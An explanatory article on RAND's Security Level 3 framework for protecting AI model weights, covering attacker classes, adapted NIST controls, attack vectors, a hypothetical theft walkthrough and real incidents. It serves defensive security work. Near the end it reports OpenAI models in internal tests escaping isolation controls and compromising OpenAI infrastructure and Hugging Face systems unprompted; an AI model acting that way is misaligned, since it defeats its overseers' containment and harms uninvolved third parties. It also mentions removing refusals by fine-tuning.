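# RAND's Security Level 3 framework for protecting AI model weights

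## What are model weights, and what does Security Level 3 mean?

Security Level 3 is the third level on a five-level scale that grades how well an AI developer protects its models from theft. A developer at this level can probably stop organized cybercriminals and its own disloyal staff from stealing a model. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. In August 2026, RAND published a framework of 262 security controls for Level 3.

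### Why weights are worth stealing

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. The trained weights hold the model's abilities. For a frontier model, meaning one at or near the current limit of capability, the weights take up terabytes of storage, but they can be copied like any other files.

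Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For running a finished model, it used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and computers to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights' structure.

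Most of a developer's safeguards are outside the weights. Ordinary customers never touch the files, but send text to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Someone running a stolen copy avoids all of these controls. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training because it changes the weights themselves. But whoever holds the weights can train them further, and Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023, using Meta's Llama 2, that doing so removes the refusals cheaply and quickly.

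A developer cannot take back stolen weights. The thief can duplicate them, sell them or post them online, and the developer has no way to find every copy or switch them all off. By 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concerned a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control in the same way when they publish weights on purpose. RAND's scale does not cover published models, because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

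RAND started with weights rather than a developer's other secrets for a practical reason, which is that weights are easier to protect. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often comes from the public web. Weights are too big to memorize and, at terabytes, hard to move without someone noticing. Most people who work with them also don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can have staff use the weights through a restricted interface.

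### How RAND built the scale

Five of the 2024 report's six authors worked at RAND: Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley. The sixth, Dan Lahav, was at Pattern Labs, an AI security company. Their main source was interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Six were government national security staff and six came from the security industry. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were four independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies and two specialists in insider threats.

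The authors first sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. They then listed 38 ways of reaching and stealing weights, generally including an attack only if they found evidence that someone had carried it out. Next, they asked the experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class. The experts reviewed draft scores, proposed corrections and debated some of them in workshops. Finally, the authors assigned defenses against a particular attack to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that attack, then adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation.

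The results are organized expert opinion. RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND did not test the levels by building a system to meet one and attacking it. It also relied on people from the companies whose security the scale would grade. They had knowledge that outsiders lack, but involving them gave those companies some influence over where the levels were set.

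The scale caught on largely because AI companies had already begun to publish policies that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models, and these policies needed a way to specify security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, covers 12 of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and lists the security of weights among their shared components. Most such risk management remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report. In 2024 RAND observed that these policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but set out no concrete plan of security measures. Numbered levels gave companies and government officials a common scale. Without one, each company's security team could interpret "secure against criminals" differently, and officials had no way to compare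 the interpretations.

Later publications have built on RAND's 2024 report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top level and takes its central term from the report. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for facilities at that same level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, applies the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, using the five attacker classes reprinted from the 2024 report. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its informants placed both companies on RAND's scale, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

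### Five levels for five attackers

Each security level (SL) corresponds to the attacker class with the same number, which RAND calls an operational capacity (OC). The last column of the table gives a rough upper limit for operations in each class.

| Level | What a system at this level can do | Matching attackers | Upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts | OC1: hobbyist hackers; experienced ones attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
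| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic efforts by professionals | OC2: individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders | OC3: leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider |
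| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4: many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from varied professions, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | OC5: the few operations that the strongest states prioritize most | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

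The classes apply to operations, not organizations. A skilled hacker group's attacks count as OC2 when they have no particular target, and as OC3 when the group spends months on one company. RAND's labels are only examples, and the stated resources take precedence over them. A gang with a hundred specialists and $10 million would exceed what SL3 is designed to stop, even if all its members were ordinary criminals.

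The third class is unusual because it includes two kinds of attacker. The outsiders are the ten professionals in the table, who have major attack infrastructure from earlier operations but start with no access to the company. The insiders have far less money and skill but start with significant access; RAND gives the example of a senior member of the research team. RAND grouped them because robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. A developer at SL3 therefore has to defend against both, since firewalls and fast software updates that would hinder outsiders do little against a researcher who already has a login, and vetting researchers does not stop outsiders.

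The fourth class of attacker, OC4, has ten times the budget of the third, a smaller increase than the hundredfold jump between the second and the third. It also has the powers of a state: legal cover for its operatives, the ability to intercept communications, and staff trained in espionage and physical break-ins as well as hacking. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year.

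RAND's scores for bribing an employee and for getting an agent hired show how the levels differ in practice. Against an ordinary technology company, RAND gave a lone professional hacker (OC2) a score of 1 for bribery, meaning a chance of success of up to 20 percent. A crime syndicate or other OC3 attacker scored 4, or 60 to 80 percent. Getting an agent hired is harder. The OC3 attacker scored only 1 for this, while a standard state operation scored 3, or 40 to 60 percent. A developer at SL2 is therefore prepared for a hacker who tries to trick an employee, but not for bribery. At SL3 it is also prepared for bribery, but it doesn't have to prepare for an agent placed by a foreign intelligence service until SL4.

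These percentages show where a defense becomes necessary, not how well it works once in place. "Success" also means real progress toward stealing the weights, which may fall well short of a complete theft. The cutoff favors the defender, since an attack with a 15 percent chance of working gets a score of 1, which RAND treats as likely infeasible for that class of attacker. The biggest practical gap may be at SL2, which leaves insiders out of its threat model even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

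### How much "likely" promises

RAND defines the first four levels by what a system "can likely thwart", without giving a percentage for "likely". A developer at SL3 therefore has good odds of stopping a given syndicate, but no guarantee. The definition of SL5 is weaker, covering what a system could plausibly be claimed to thwart, and in 2024 RAND considered that level out of reach with existing technology.

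Those odds also apply to one operation at a time, and because a theft is permanent, the developer has to stop every attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that a system defeats nine in ten serious attempts. If ten groups each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. RAND makes the same point about its feasibility scores, noting that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than any single one.

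The experts RAND interviewed strongly agreed on the measures needed for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed modestly about SL3, with some wanting the bar slightly higher, some slightly lower, and others wanting to add or drop a few measures. They disagreed much more about the levels above it. One view was that the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker, and another was that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL3 is therefore the highest level on which the experts broadly agreed, which makes it a sensible place to begin writing detailed requirements.

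RAND also thought it might have underestimated the threat, because attackers have methods that defenders do not yet know about and sophisticated intrusions often go undiscovered for years. Strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A developer can guard its main servers well and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten copy on a less protected machine.

A security control is a specified safeguard that an organization must have in place and an assessor can check, such as a rule that a second person must approve any export of the weights. A security level defined by the attacker it can likely stop, such as a crime syndicate, needs a list of controls so that engineers know what to build and assessors know what to check.

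The 2024 report suggested benchmark measures for each level, including two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. But RAND called these benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and said security teams could depart from them. In its August 2026 framework, RAND tries to give the full list of measures for SL3.

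## What did RAND publish in August 2026, and how is it built?

RAND's August 2026 framework contains 262 controls that address 31 attack vectors, or distinct ways of reaching and stealing the weights. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue usually called SP 800-53. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US agency that writes security standards for federal computer systems.

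RAND's choice of an existing catalogue fits its 2024 report, which treated existing security frameworks as a foundation that developers would need to add to in order to protect weights. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had also called for a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier developers.

RAND published other work on AI security in 2026 that is easy to confuse with the framework. The July report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers 44 attack vectors against algorithmic insights and leaves each organization to decide which of its insights need protection. The August 4 report on Level 5 data centers calls for one-way data links and software that operators cannot readily change. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) give security advice for each phase of an AI system's life in *AI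 Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, which they say is not meant to replace compliance frameworks.

### How NIST's catalogue works

SP 800-53 lists safeguards, called controls, against dangers including hostile attacks, foreign intelligence services, human error and natural disasters. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for Access Control and PS for Personnel Security. Within a family, each control has a number, a statement of what the organization or its system must do, and a discussion of how to apply it.

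AC-7, for example, requires a system to limit a user's consecutive failed logins within a given period and then to respond, for instance by locking the account. NIST leaves the number of attempts and the period blank. One company might allow five attempts in 15 minutes, while another allows 50 in an hour. A weather office and a weapons laboratory can therefore use the same catalogue, but much of a control's strength depends on what each organization writes in.

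Many controls have enhancements, which are optional additions numbered in parentheses. AC-7(2), for instance, requires a system to wipe a mobile device after too many failed logins. The catalogue has roughly 300 controls and 700 enhancements, far more than most systems need.

NIST therefore publishes three baselines, or starting selections, in a companion volume called SP 800-53B. To choose one, a federal agency separately estimates the harm that would result if someone read a system's information without permission, altered it or made it unavailable. The worst of the three estimates determines the baseline, which is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The agency then tailors the baseline by filling in the blanks, removing controls that don't apply and adding others to address its risks.

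An overlay is a ready-made set of such changes for a whole sector or technology. NIST wrote one for industrial control systems, where locking out an operator after a few mistyped passwords could be dangerous in an emergency. Overlays save each organization from working out the same changes alone, and they give assessors one version to check.

US agencies generally take their security controls from this catalogue, according to the *SAFEAI Full Report* by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. MITRE also says that AI greatly expands the ways to attack a computer system. A catalogue for general information technology therefore needs some adjustment to fit an AI developer.

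### From general controls to controls for weights

RAND's levels depend on the attacker, whereas an agency picks a NIST baseline by how bad a loss would be, whoever or whatever causes it. The theft of a dangerous model would be a severe harm by any measure, so RAND could have told developers to adopt NIST's high baseline instead.

As a result, the high baseline includes many entries that have little to do with theft. Of its 370 entries, 35 belong to the contingency planning family, which covers things such as backup sites and disaster recovery. Even the low baseline requires emergency lighting. These precautions are sensible for a data center, but they hardly slow down a thief. Backups can even make theft easier, because each backup of the weights is another copy to guard.

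All three NIST baselines also leave out controls in the catalogue that would be useful for protecting weights. One, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve specified actions. Another, SC-7(10), requires an organization to prevent the unauthorized removal of data (exfiltration) and to test whether it can do so. Anyone selecting controls for weights therefore has to draw on the whole catalogue.

An organization adapting SP 800-53 can keep a control, change it, drop it or write a new one. The examples here are based on NIST's text, and RAND's own decisions may differ. The organization can keep the rule on failed logins, since stolen or guessed passwords work the same way at an AI company as anywhere else. SC-7, which covers monitoring traffic at a network's edge, needs to change to include a cap on outgoing data, because weight files are so large that a cap would hinder their theft much more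 than the theft of a short document. The organization can drop the control on emergency lighting. It would need to write a new control to require staff to use a model through an interface that never gives them the file, because NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general and has no control specifically for weights.

The other part of the method is linking controls to attack vectors. Hodgson and colleagues' guide shows what such a link can look like. In the guide's table of controls for model weights, RAND tells organizations to encrypt weights and restrict access to authorized staff. Beside this it lists the threats reduced, including model theft and attacks through suppliers, and gives a one-sentence reason. The threat names come from outside lists, such as those of OWASP, a software security nonprofit.

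These links let a security team look up an attack, such as bribing an employee, find every control meant to stop it, and judge whether there are enough. The team can also look up a control to see what protection it would lose by leaving it out, which is useful when money is short. The links also make substitutes easier to judge, because a company can show that a new safeguard covers the same attacks as the one it replaces.

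IAPS points out that a framework organized by functions, such as governance or insider security, helps against unknown risks as well as known ones. A team that instead judged every control by its links to a fixed list of attack vectors might undervalue incident response, which is useful against attacks nobody has thought of yet. RAND gets some of the benefit of both approaches by starting from NIST's catalogue, which covers an organization's security functions broadly, and linking the controls to attack vectors.

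A link also shows only that a control bears on an attack, not how much it helps. Suppose three controls address stolen passwords and all depend on the same login server. An intruder who takes over that server defeats all three. In its 2024 benchmarks, RAND wanted two independent layers of security at Level 3. To establish that independence, someone has to trace what each control depends on, because a count of the controls listed against each vector doesn't show it.

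### Least privilege as a worked example

AC-6, NIST's control for least privilege, is a short requirement that can involve a lot of work. It limits users, and programs acting on their behalf, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. The low baseline omits AC-6. The moderate baseline includes it with six enhancements, and the high baseline adds a seventh, which restricts the use of powerful commands over a network.

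The table shows how AC-6 and three of its enhancements apply to weights. The middle column, including its numbers, is illustrative and is not RAND's wording.

| NIST requirement, in paraphrase | Possible version for weights | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6: Allow only the access that assigned tasks require | Nobody's everyday account can read weight files; programs that run the model can read them but cannot write copies elsewhere | A list of every human and automated account that can read weights, with the task that justifies each |
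| AC-6(5): Restrict privileged accounts to [named people or roles] | Only six storage administrators hold such accounts, and they use them for nothing else | The storage system's actual settings, to compare with the approved list |
| AC-6(7): Review privileges every [period] and remove those no longer needed | Review every 30 days, and whenever someone changes teams | Records of recent reviews, including any access that reviewers took away |
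| AC-6(9): Log the use of privileged functions | Log every attempt to read a weight file, and keep the logs where storage administrators cannot alter them | Logs from a day that the assessor picks |

Most of the difficulty is deciding what access a task requires. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings can reasonably argue that the job requires the weights. Even read strictly, AC-6 would let that person copy the whole file to a laptop if the company had approved it as part of the job. The version in the table avoids this problem by letting the researcher use the weights without having a copy. The researcher submits experiments to a protected system, which runs them on the weights and returns the results.

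Automated accounts need the same scrutiny as people's accounts. A training run reads and writes weights many times, because developers save intermediate versions called checkpoints in case the run fails. A server that answers customers only needs to read the finished version. An evaluation program may only need to send questions and receive answers. If all three run under one account with full access, an intruder who breaks into the evaluation program can take all the weights. Checkpoints need protection too, since one from late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

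NIST's guide to assessments, SP 800-53A, describes three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing the system. The table mainly covers the first. In an interview, an assessor might ask an engineer what happens when a model fails overnight while the approved administrator is asleep. The answer could reveal a shared emergency password that isn't in any policy. For a test, the assessor could log in with an ordinary researcher's account and try to copy a weight file. The assessor could also check whether any administrator can grant themselves access, because a short list of authorized people offers little protection if dozens of others can add themselves.

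AC-6 helps most against stolen credentials, because it reduces the number of accounts that can access the weights. It also limits what most employees could take if they turned against the company. It doesn't protect against the few people whose jobs require access, so a developer at Level 3 needs other controls for them.

### What the number 262 shows

NIST's own baselines provide a yardstick for the size of RAND's list. The usual totals count each enhancement as a separate entry.

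| NIST baseline | Controls | Enhancements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 131 | 18 | 149 |
| Moderate | 177 | 110 | 287 |
| High | 188 | 182 | 370 |

If RAND counted enhancements the same way, its framework is slightly smaller than the moderate baseline and has about 70 percent as many entries as the high one. If it counted only main controls and folded the enhancements into them, its total of 262 is well above the high baseline's 188. The first reading is more plausible because SP 800-53 has only about 300 main controls, including many on privacy and disaster recovery. A list of 262 main controls would have to include most of those or add a great many new ones.

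A lower total than NIST's moderate baseline would not make RAND's framework weaker, because the framework is meant only to prevent theft and can leave out controls such as those that keep a service running during a flood. The totals also cover different controls. NIST's three baselines exclude the program management family, which applies to an organization as a whole. That family includes PM-12, which requires a program against insider threats, one of the two types of threat Level 3 addresses.

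Entries also vary widely in size. AC-6 is a single sentence, while AC-2, on managing user accounts, has a dozen lettered parts covering tasks from approving new accounts to closing old ones. Each counts as one control. An author could split AC-2 into 12 entries without requiring more security, or merge several controls and appear to require less.

The count of 262 entries is most useful as a rough guide to the work involved. For each control, a developer needs a person responsible for it, evidence that it works and a routine for keeping that evidence current. If each entry needed three pieces of evidence, an assessor would have nearly 800 to review. That is a substantial project, but a familiar one for companies that sell computing services to the US government. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, set its high baseline under the catalogue's fifth revision at 410 entries,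 more than NIST's own high baseline.

### Familiar controls and the checklist problem

One of the best arguments for using SP 800-53 is that large cloud providers already have documents and outside assessments for controls in its catalogue. Frontier developers run much of their computing in other companies' data centers, so a developer can rely on a provider's assessed controls for matters such as guards and locked server rooms, and concentrate on the controls it has to handle itself. Assessors also know the format, so although they would have to learn how weights move through a company, they would not need a new method for collecting and judging evidence.

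The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is also an overlay on the SP 800-53 catalogue, for similar reasons. According to a page from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the drafters chose this format because high-security organizations already use the catalogue and can easily adopt an overlay, and because an overlay shows exactly what is new. Engineers at a developer that already follows NIST's controls can therefore go straight to the differences.

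The main objection is that a company can satisfy a checklist without being able to stop an attacker. The retailer Target received certification under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, criminals got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, reached its payment systems and took about 40 million card numbers. A 2014 staff report for the US Senate Commerce Committee found that Target appeared not to have acted on several automated warnings during the attack from detection software it had bought.

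Complying with SP 800-53 has not guaranteed safety either. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence got into at least nine US federal agencies by tampering with updates to SolarWinds network software, although agencies generally follow NIST's process, according to MITRE. Level 3 is not meant to stop attackers as strong as Russian intelligence, so this case is weaker evidence about it than the Target breach, where the thieves were the kind of organized criminals it covers.

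Part of the problem is that a catalogue leaves some choices to the organization. A company can fill in a blank with a lenient value, or draw the boundary of the assessed system so narrowly that it leaves out a forgotten copy of the weights. An overlay can prevent the first by specifying the values. To prevent the second, it would have to require a search for every copy of the weights before the company draws the boundary, and assessors would have to check that the search was thorough.

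NIST distinguishes a safeguard's functionality, or how strong it is, from its assurance, or how much confidence there is that it works as intended. A checklist tends to merge the two. For example, a company may have a strong encryption system but little evidence that staff have set it up properly. Assurance is especially important for model weights because a theft can't be undone.

In 2024 RAND recommended that developers go beyond following a list of controls and hire outside specialists to attack their systems as real adversaries would, a practice known as red-teaming. In NIST's SP 800-53, control CA-8 requires penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, and CA-8(2) adds exercises that simulate a real adversary's attempts. But NIST includes CA-8 only in its high baseline and CA-8(2) in none of its three baselines, so an organization that did no more than adopt a baseline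 could skip the most direct test of whether its other controls work.

Level 3 suits such tests because a developer could hire a team with the same resources as the criminal operation in RAND's definition and see whether the team reaches the weights. The test would cost up to $1 million, which a company that spends far more on training a single model can afford. Nobody could stage a realistic test of Level 5. Even at Level 3, testers cannot threaten employees' families, and employees may respond differently to a fake bribe than to a real one. Passing once is also weak evidence of security, since a system that stops only half of all serious attempts would pass a single test half the time.

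## Which attacks must a developer at this level withstand?

RAND's 2026 framework covers 31 attack vectors, seven fewer than its 2024 report did. The 2024 report sorted the vectors into nine categories and scored their feasibility. Those scores help explain why defending against a crime syndicate takes so much more than defending against a lone professional hacker.

### The routes to the weights

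A theft usually combines several attack vectors. RAND limited its 2024 list to attacks that help someone reach, access or copy weights, so it left out sabotage such as poisoning a model's training data. The list includes wiretaps, extortion and even a military takeover as well as hacking.

The table divides the 38 vectors by their 2024 score for OC3 attackers (crime syndicates and insiders), where 1 means likely infeasible.

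| 2024 category | How it leads to the weights | Score above 1 for OC3 | Score of 1 for OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | The attacker's program runs on a company machine and works toward the weights from there | Flaws with a patch available; reported flaws without a full patch; individual undiscovered flaws; a large supply of undiscovered flaws | None |
| Compromising existing credentials | The attacker logs in as someone who has access | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; expanding access from a first account | None |
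| Undermining the access control system | The attacker defeats the system that decides who gets in | Flaws in encryption or authentication; flaws in code; secret material that undermines a protocol | Intentional backdoors |
| Bypassing the primary security system | The attacker finds a route that the main defenses do not cover | Incorrect settings; less secure copies; less secure ways to log in | None |
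| AI-specific attacks | The attacker goes through AI software or the model itself | Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; distillation | Extraction |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | The attacker reaches an isolated network or intercepts data | Access to disconnected networks; eavesdropping and wiretaps | Side channels |
| Unauthorized physical access | The attacker gets to the machines, or gets a device to them | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere | Evading entry controls; penetrating hardware security; armed break-in; military takeover |
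| Supply chain attacks | The attacker comes in through a supplier | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with information | None |
| Human intelligence | The attacker gets help from people or from the organization itself | Bribery; extortion; access the organization has approved | Planted job candidates; leverage over the organization |

An undiscovered flaw, or zero-day, is one that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no update fixes it. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out secret data from physical traces of a computer's activity, such as the signals it gives off. Extraction and distillation both start from a model's answers instead of its files. Extraction means calculating the weights from those answers, while distillation means training another model to imitate the first. The imitation has different weights, but RAND included mimicry in its scope alongside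 theft and copying.

Some of these attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and rated planting portable devices as feasible even for amateurs. Most of the nine attacks in the last column require force, long preparation or the powers of a state.

Among physical attacks, OC3 attackers score 3 for direct access to sensitive systems but only 1 for evading the entry controls that protect them. These scores seem contradictory, but each probably describes whichever attacker in the class is best placed to carry out that attack. An employee with a badge doesn't need to evade entry controls, while a criminal group abroad has no badge but can buy undiscovered software flaws that few employees could find.

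### Why 31 instead of 38?

Removing the nine infeasible attacks would leave 29 vectors, but the framework has 31. In the 2024 text, RAND counted eight attacks that only OC4 or OC5 could feasibly carry out, and removing those would leave 30. With either count, RAND cannot have arrived at 31 just by applying its old cutoff to its old scores.

RAND could have reached the new total by raising the score of an attack that has become easier since 2024, dividing a broad vector into two, or adding a new one. Model extraction is a plausible candidate for a raised score, since RAND had marked it as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly. If RAND also merged or dropped any of the original 29, the framework has more than two entries that those 29 don't account for.

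The totals alone do not show whether the 31 entries in the new list all come from the 38 in the 2024 list, or which entries RAND dropped, merged or added. RAND also expanded the list to 44 entries to cover algorithmic insights. A security team that planned around the 2024 list should compare it with the 31-entry list line by line rather than assume that RAND only removed entries.

### How feasible is each attack?

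On RAND's scale, where 5 means a better than 80 percent chance of success, three attacks with the same score for OC3 have quite different scores for weaker attackers:

| Attack vector, with 2024 scores | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
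| Bribing an employee or gaining their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Even an amateur has roughly even odds of exploiting a publicly known flaw, because other people often publish tools for doing so. The company's only protection may be to have installed the update. Compromising a supplier takes more work, since the attacker has to break into one company to get at another. Bribery requires money, a way to approach the right person and a willingness to risk exposure, and a syndicate has enough of all three to score 4.

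If every vector with a score above 1 counts as feasible, amateurs (OC1) have 10 feasible attacks, lone professionals (OC2) have 15, OC3 attackers have 29, OC4 attackers have 37 and OC5 attackers have all 38. By this measure, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the largest on the scale. A developer taking that step has to start defending against extortion, wiretaps and intruders in its buildings, threats that a security team used to dealing with hackers may never have handled.

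According to RAND, the experts' opinions varied little on digital attacks but a great deal on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and access to isolated networks. Eight of the 14 attacks that first become feasible at OC3 come from those four categories. As with the security measures, though, the experts agreed much more about attackers up to OC3 than about stronger ones.

Each score combines three judgments: whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead despite the cost and risk. RAND assumed that the target has only the commonly available security of Level 1, plus any particular defense the attack is aimed at, such as tamper-resistant hardware. A developer with better security than this should face lower odds than the scores suggest.

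Other changes since 2024 have raised the odds that an attack succeeds. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: deceiving staff, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the search for undiscovered software flaws (zero-days), which AI has since made much faster. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* warns that the AI capabilities that help defenders repair software can also help attackers steal credentials and exploit vulnerabilities. Crime syndicates (OC3) already scored 4 for finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, so the larger change may be for lone professionals (OC2), who scored only 2. If AI tools let one person do work that used to take ten specialists, some OC2 operations will start to resemble OC3 ones.

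### A theft from start to finish

A hypothetical criminal group of ten people sets out to steal a model and demand a ransom for it, using only methods that score at least 3 for OC3 on RAND's 2024 scale.

The group begins by calling employees and posing as the company's technical support until someone gives up a login. This kind of deception, known as social engineering, scores 5. The company can stop the attack at this step by requiring more than a password to log in. Relying on staff to spot the deception is much riskier. If each of 500 employees had a 1 percent chance of being fooled, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being fooled would be more than 99 percent.

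The stolen account belongs to someone in sales, who has no access to weights. The group uses it to look for better access and finds a password that an engineer once pasted into a shared document. Expanding access from a first account also scores 5. The company can still stop the group before it takes anything irreplaceable, either by limiting what each account can reach or by noticing that a salesperson has started to browse engineering systems.

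The group uses the engineer's access to find the main store of weights, which is well guarded. It then looks for another copy and finds a late checkpoint that a research team left on a test server after an experiment. Attacks through less secure copies score 3. The company could have blocked this attack months earlier by tracking every copy and deleting those it no longer needed.

The group still has to get the file out. At a steady 100 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 44 hours to send. An alarm for large transfers could alert staff in time to cut the connection, and a limit on outgoing data could make the theft take months. The group can send the file slowly to avoid attention, but must then stay hidden for longer. None of RAND's 38 vectors is specifically about moving the data out, even though every remote theft of a complete weight file requires this step. A developer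 that plans its defenses only from this list could give the step too little attention.

After the transfer, the company can close the accounts, call the police and refuse to pay, but the group keeps the model.

The group has to succeed at every step, so the company can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. But a failure at the start barely sets the group back, because if one person hangs up, it can call someone else. It could also bribe an engineer and skip the phone calls and the search for passwords, or find a flaw in the company's software that might take it straight to the test server. The company has better odds at the later steps, since there are fewer copies of the weights than employees, and fewer ways to move terabytes than to send an email.

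The scores indicate which steps to take seriously, but they don't give the group's overall chance of success. RAND already considered any earlier attacks that an attack depends on when judging whether an attacker could carry it out, so multiplying the scores for each step would count those obstacles twice.

### What is known about real thefts

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light since. Faisal describes security reviews from December 2026 that warn of catastrophic misuse if someone steals OpenAI's or Anthropic's most advanced models.

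The two leaks that RAND counted in 2024 do not contradict this finding, because both began with the developer choosing to give the weights to outsiders, not with a break-in. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Security on the developers' own servers could not have protected those copies.

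Outsiders have broken into AI developers without any known theft of model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the models that AI companies use internally, lists a 2023 hack of OpenAI's internal messaging system as a security lapse. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the hack in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public.

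Two incidents in 2025 match other entries on RAND's list. In January, the security company Wiz found that incorrect settings had left a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. The database contained chat histories and secret keys. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data about some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. This was an attack through a vendor with access to information, though the information was unrelated to weights.

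In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only ordinary queries to the public interface. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI changed its interface to make the attack harder. One layer is far from a working model, which fits RAND's low score for extraction.

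A more recent breach had no human attacker. OpenAI reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, its own models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and which nobody had instructed them to target. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use, but it shows that an AI system can get past a frontier developer's defenses from the inside. RAND's 2024 attacker classes describe people and their budgets, so a model acting on its own doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

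Ordinary criminals have also stolen closely guarded files from companies with large security budgets. RAND cites the 2022 theft of Microsoft source code by Lapsus$, a group whose known members included teenagers. Microsoft found that the group's methods included paying its targets' employees for their logins. Source code is much smaller than a frontier model's weights, so the thieves did not have to move terabytes unnoticed, but the earlier steps were much the same as in a theft of weights.

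The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if thefts usually become public. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a company that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after its 2023 breach. If each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay secret about half the time, compared with less than 1 percent of the time if the chance were 80 percent.

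The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for states. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by highly resourced states that they knew of had never become public. Criminals who want a ransom or a buyer have to tell someone what they have, and a stolen model posted online would quickly attract attention. The public record is therefore better evidence about the attackers Level 3 covers than about intelligence agencies. It could still omit a quiet ransom payment, a private sale to a competitor or an employee who took a copy and never used it.

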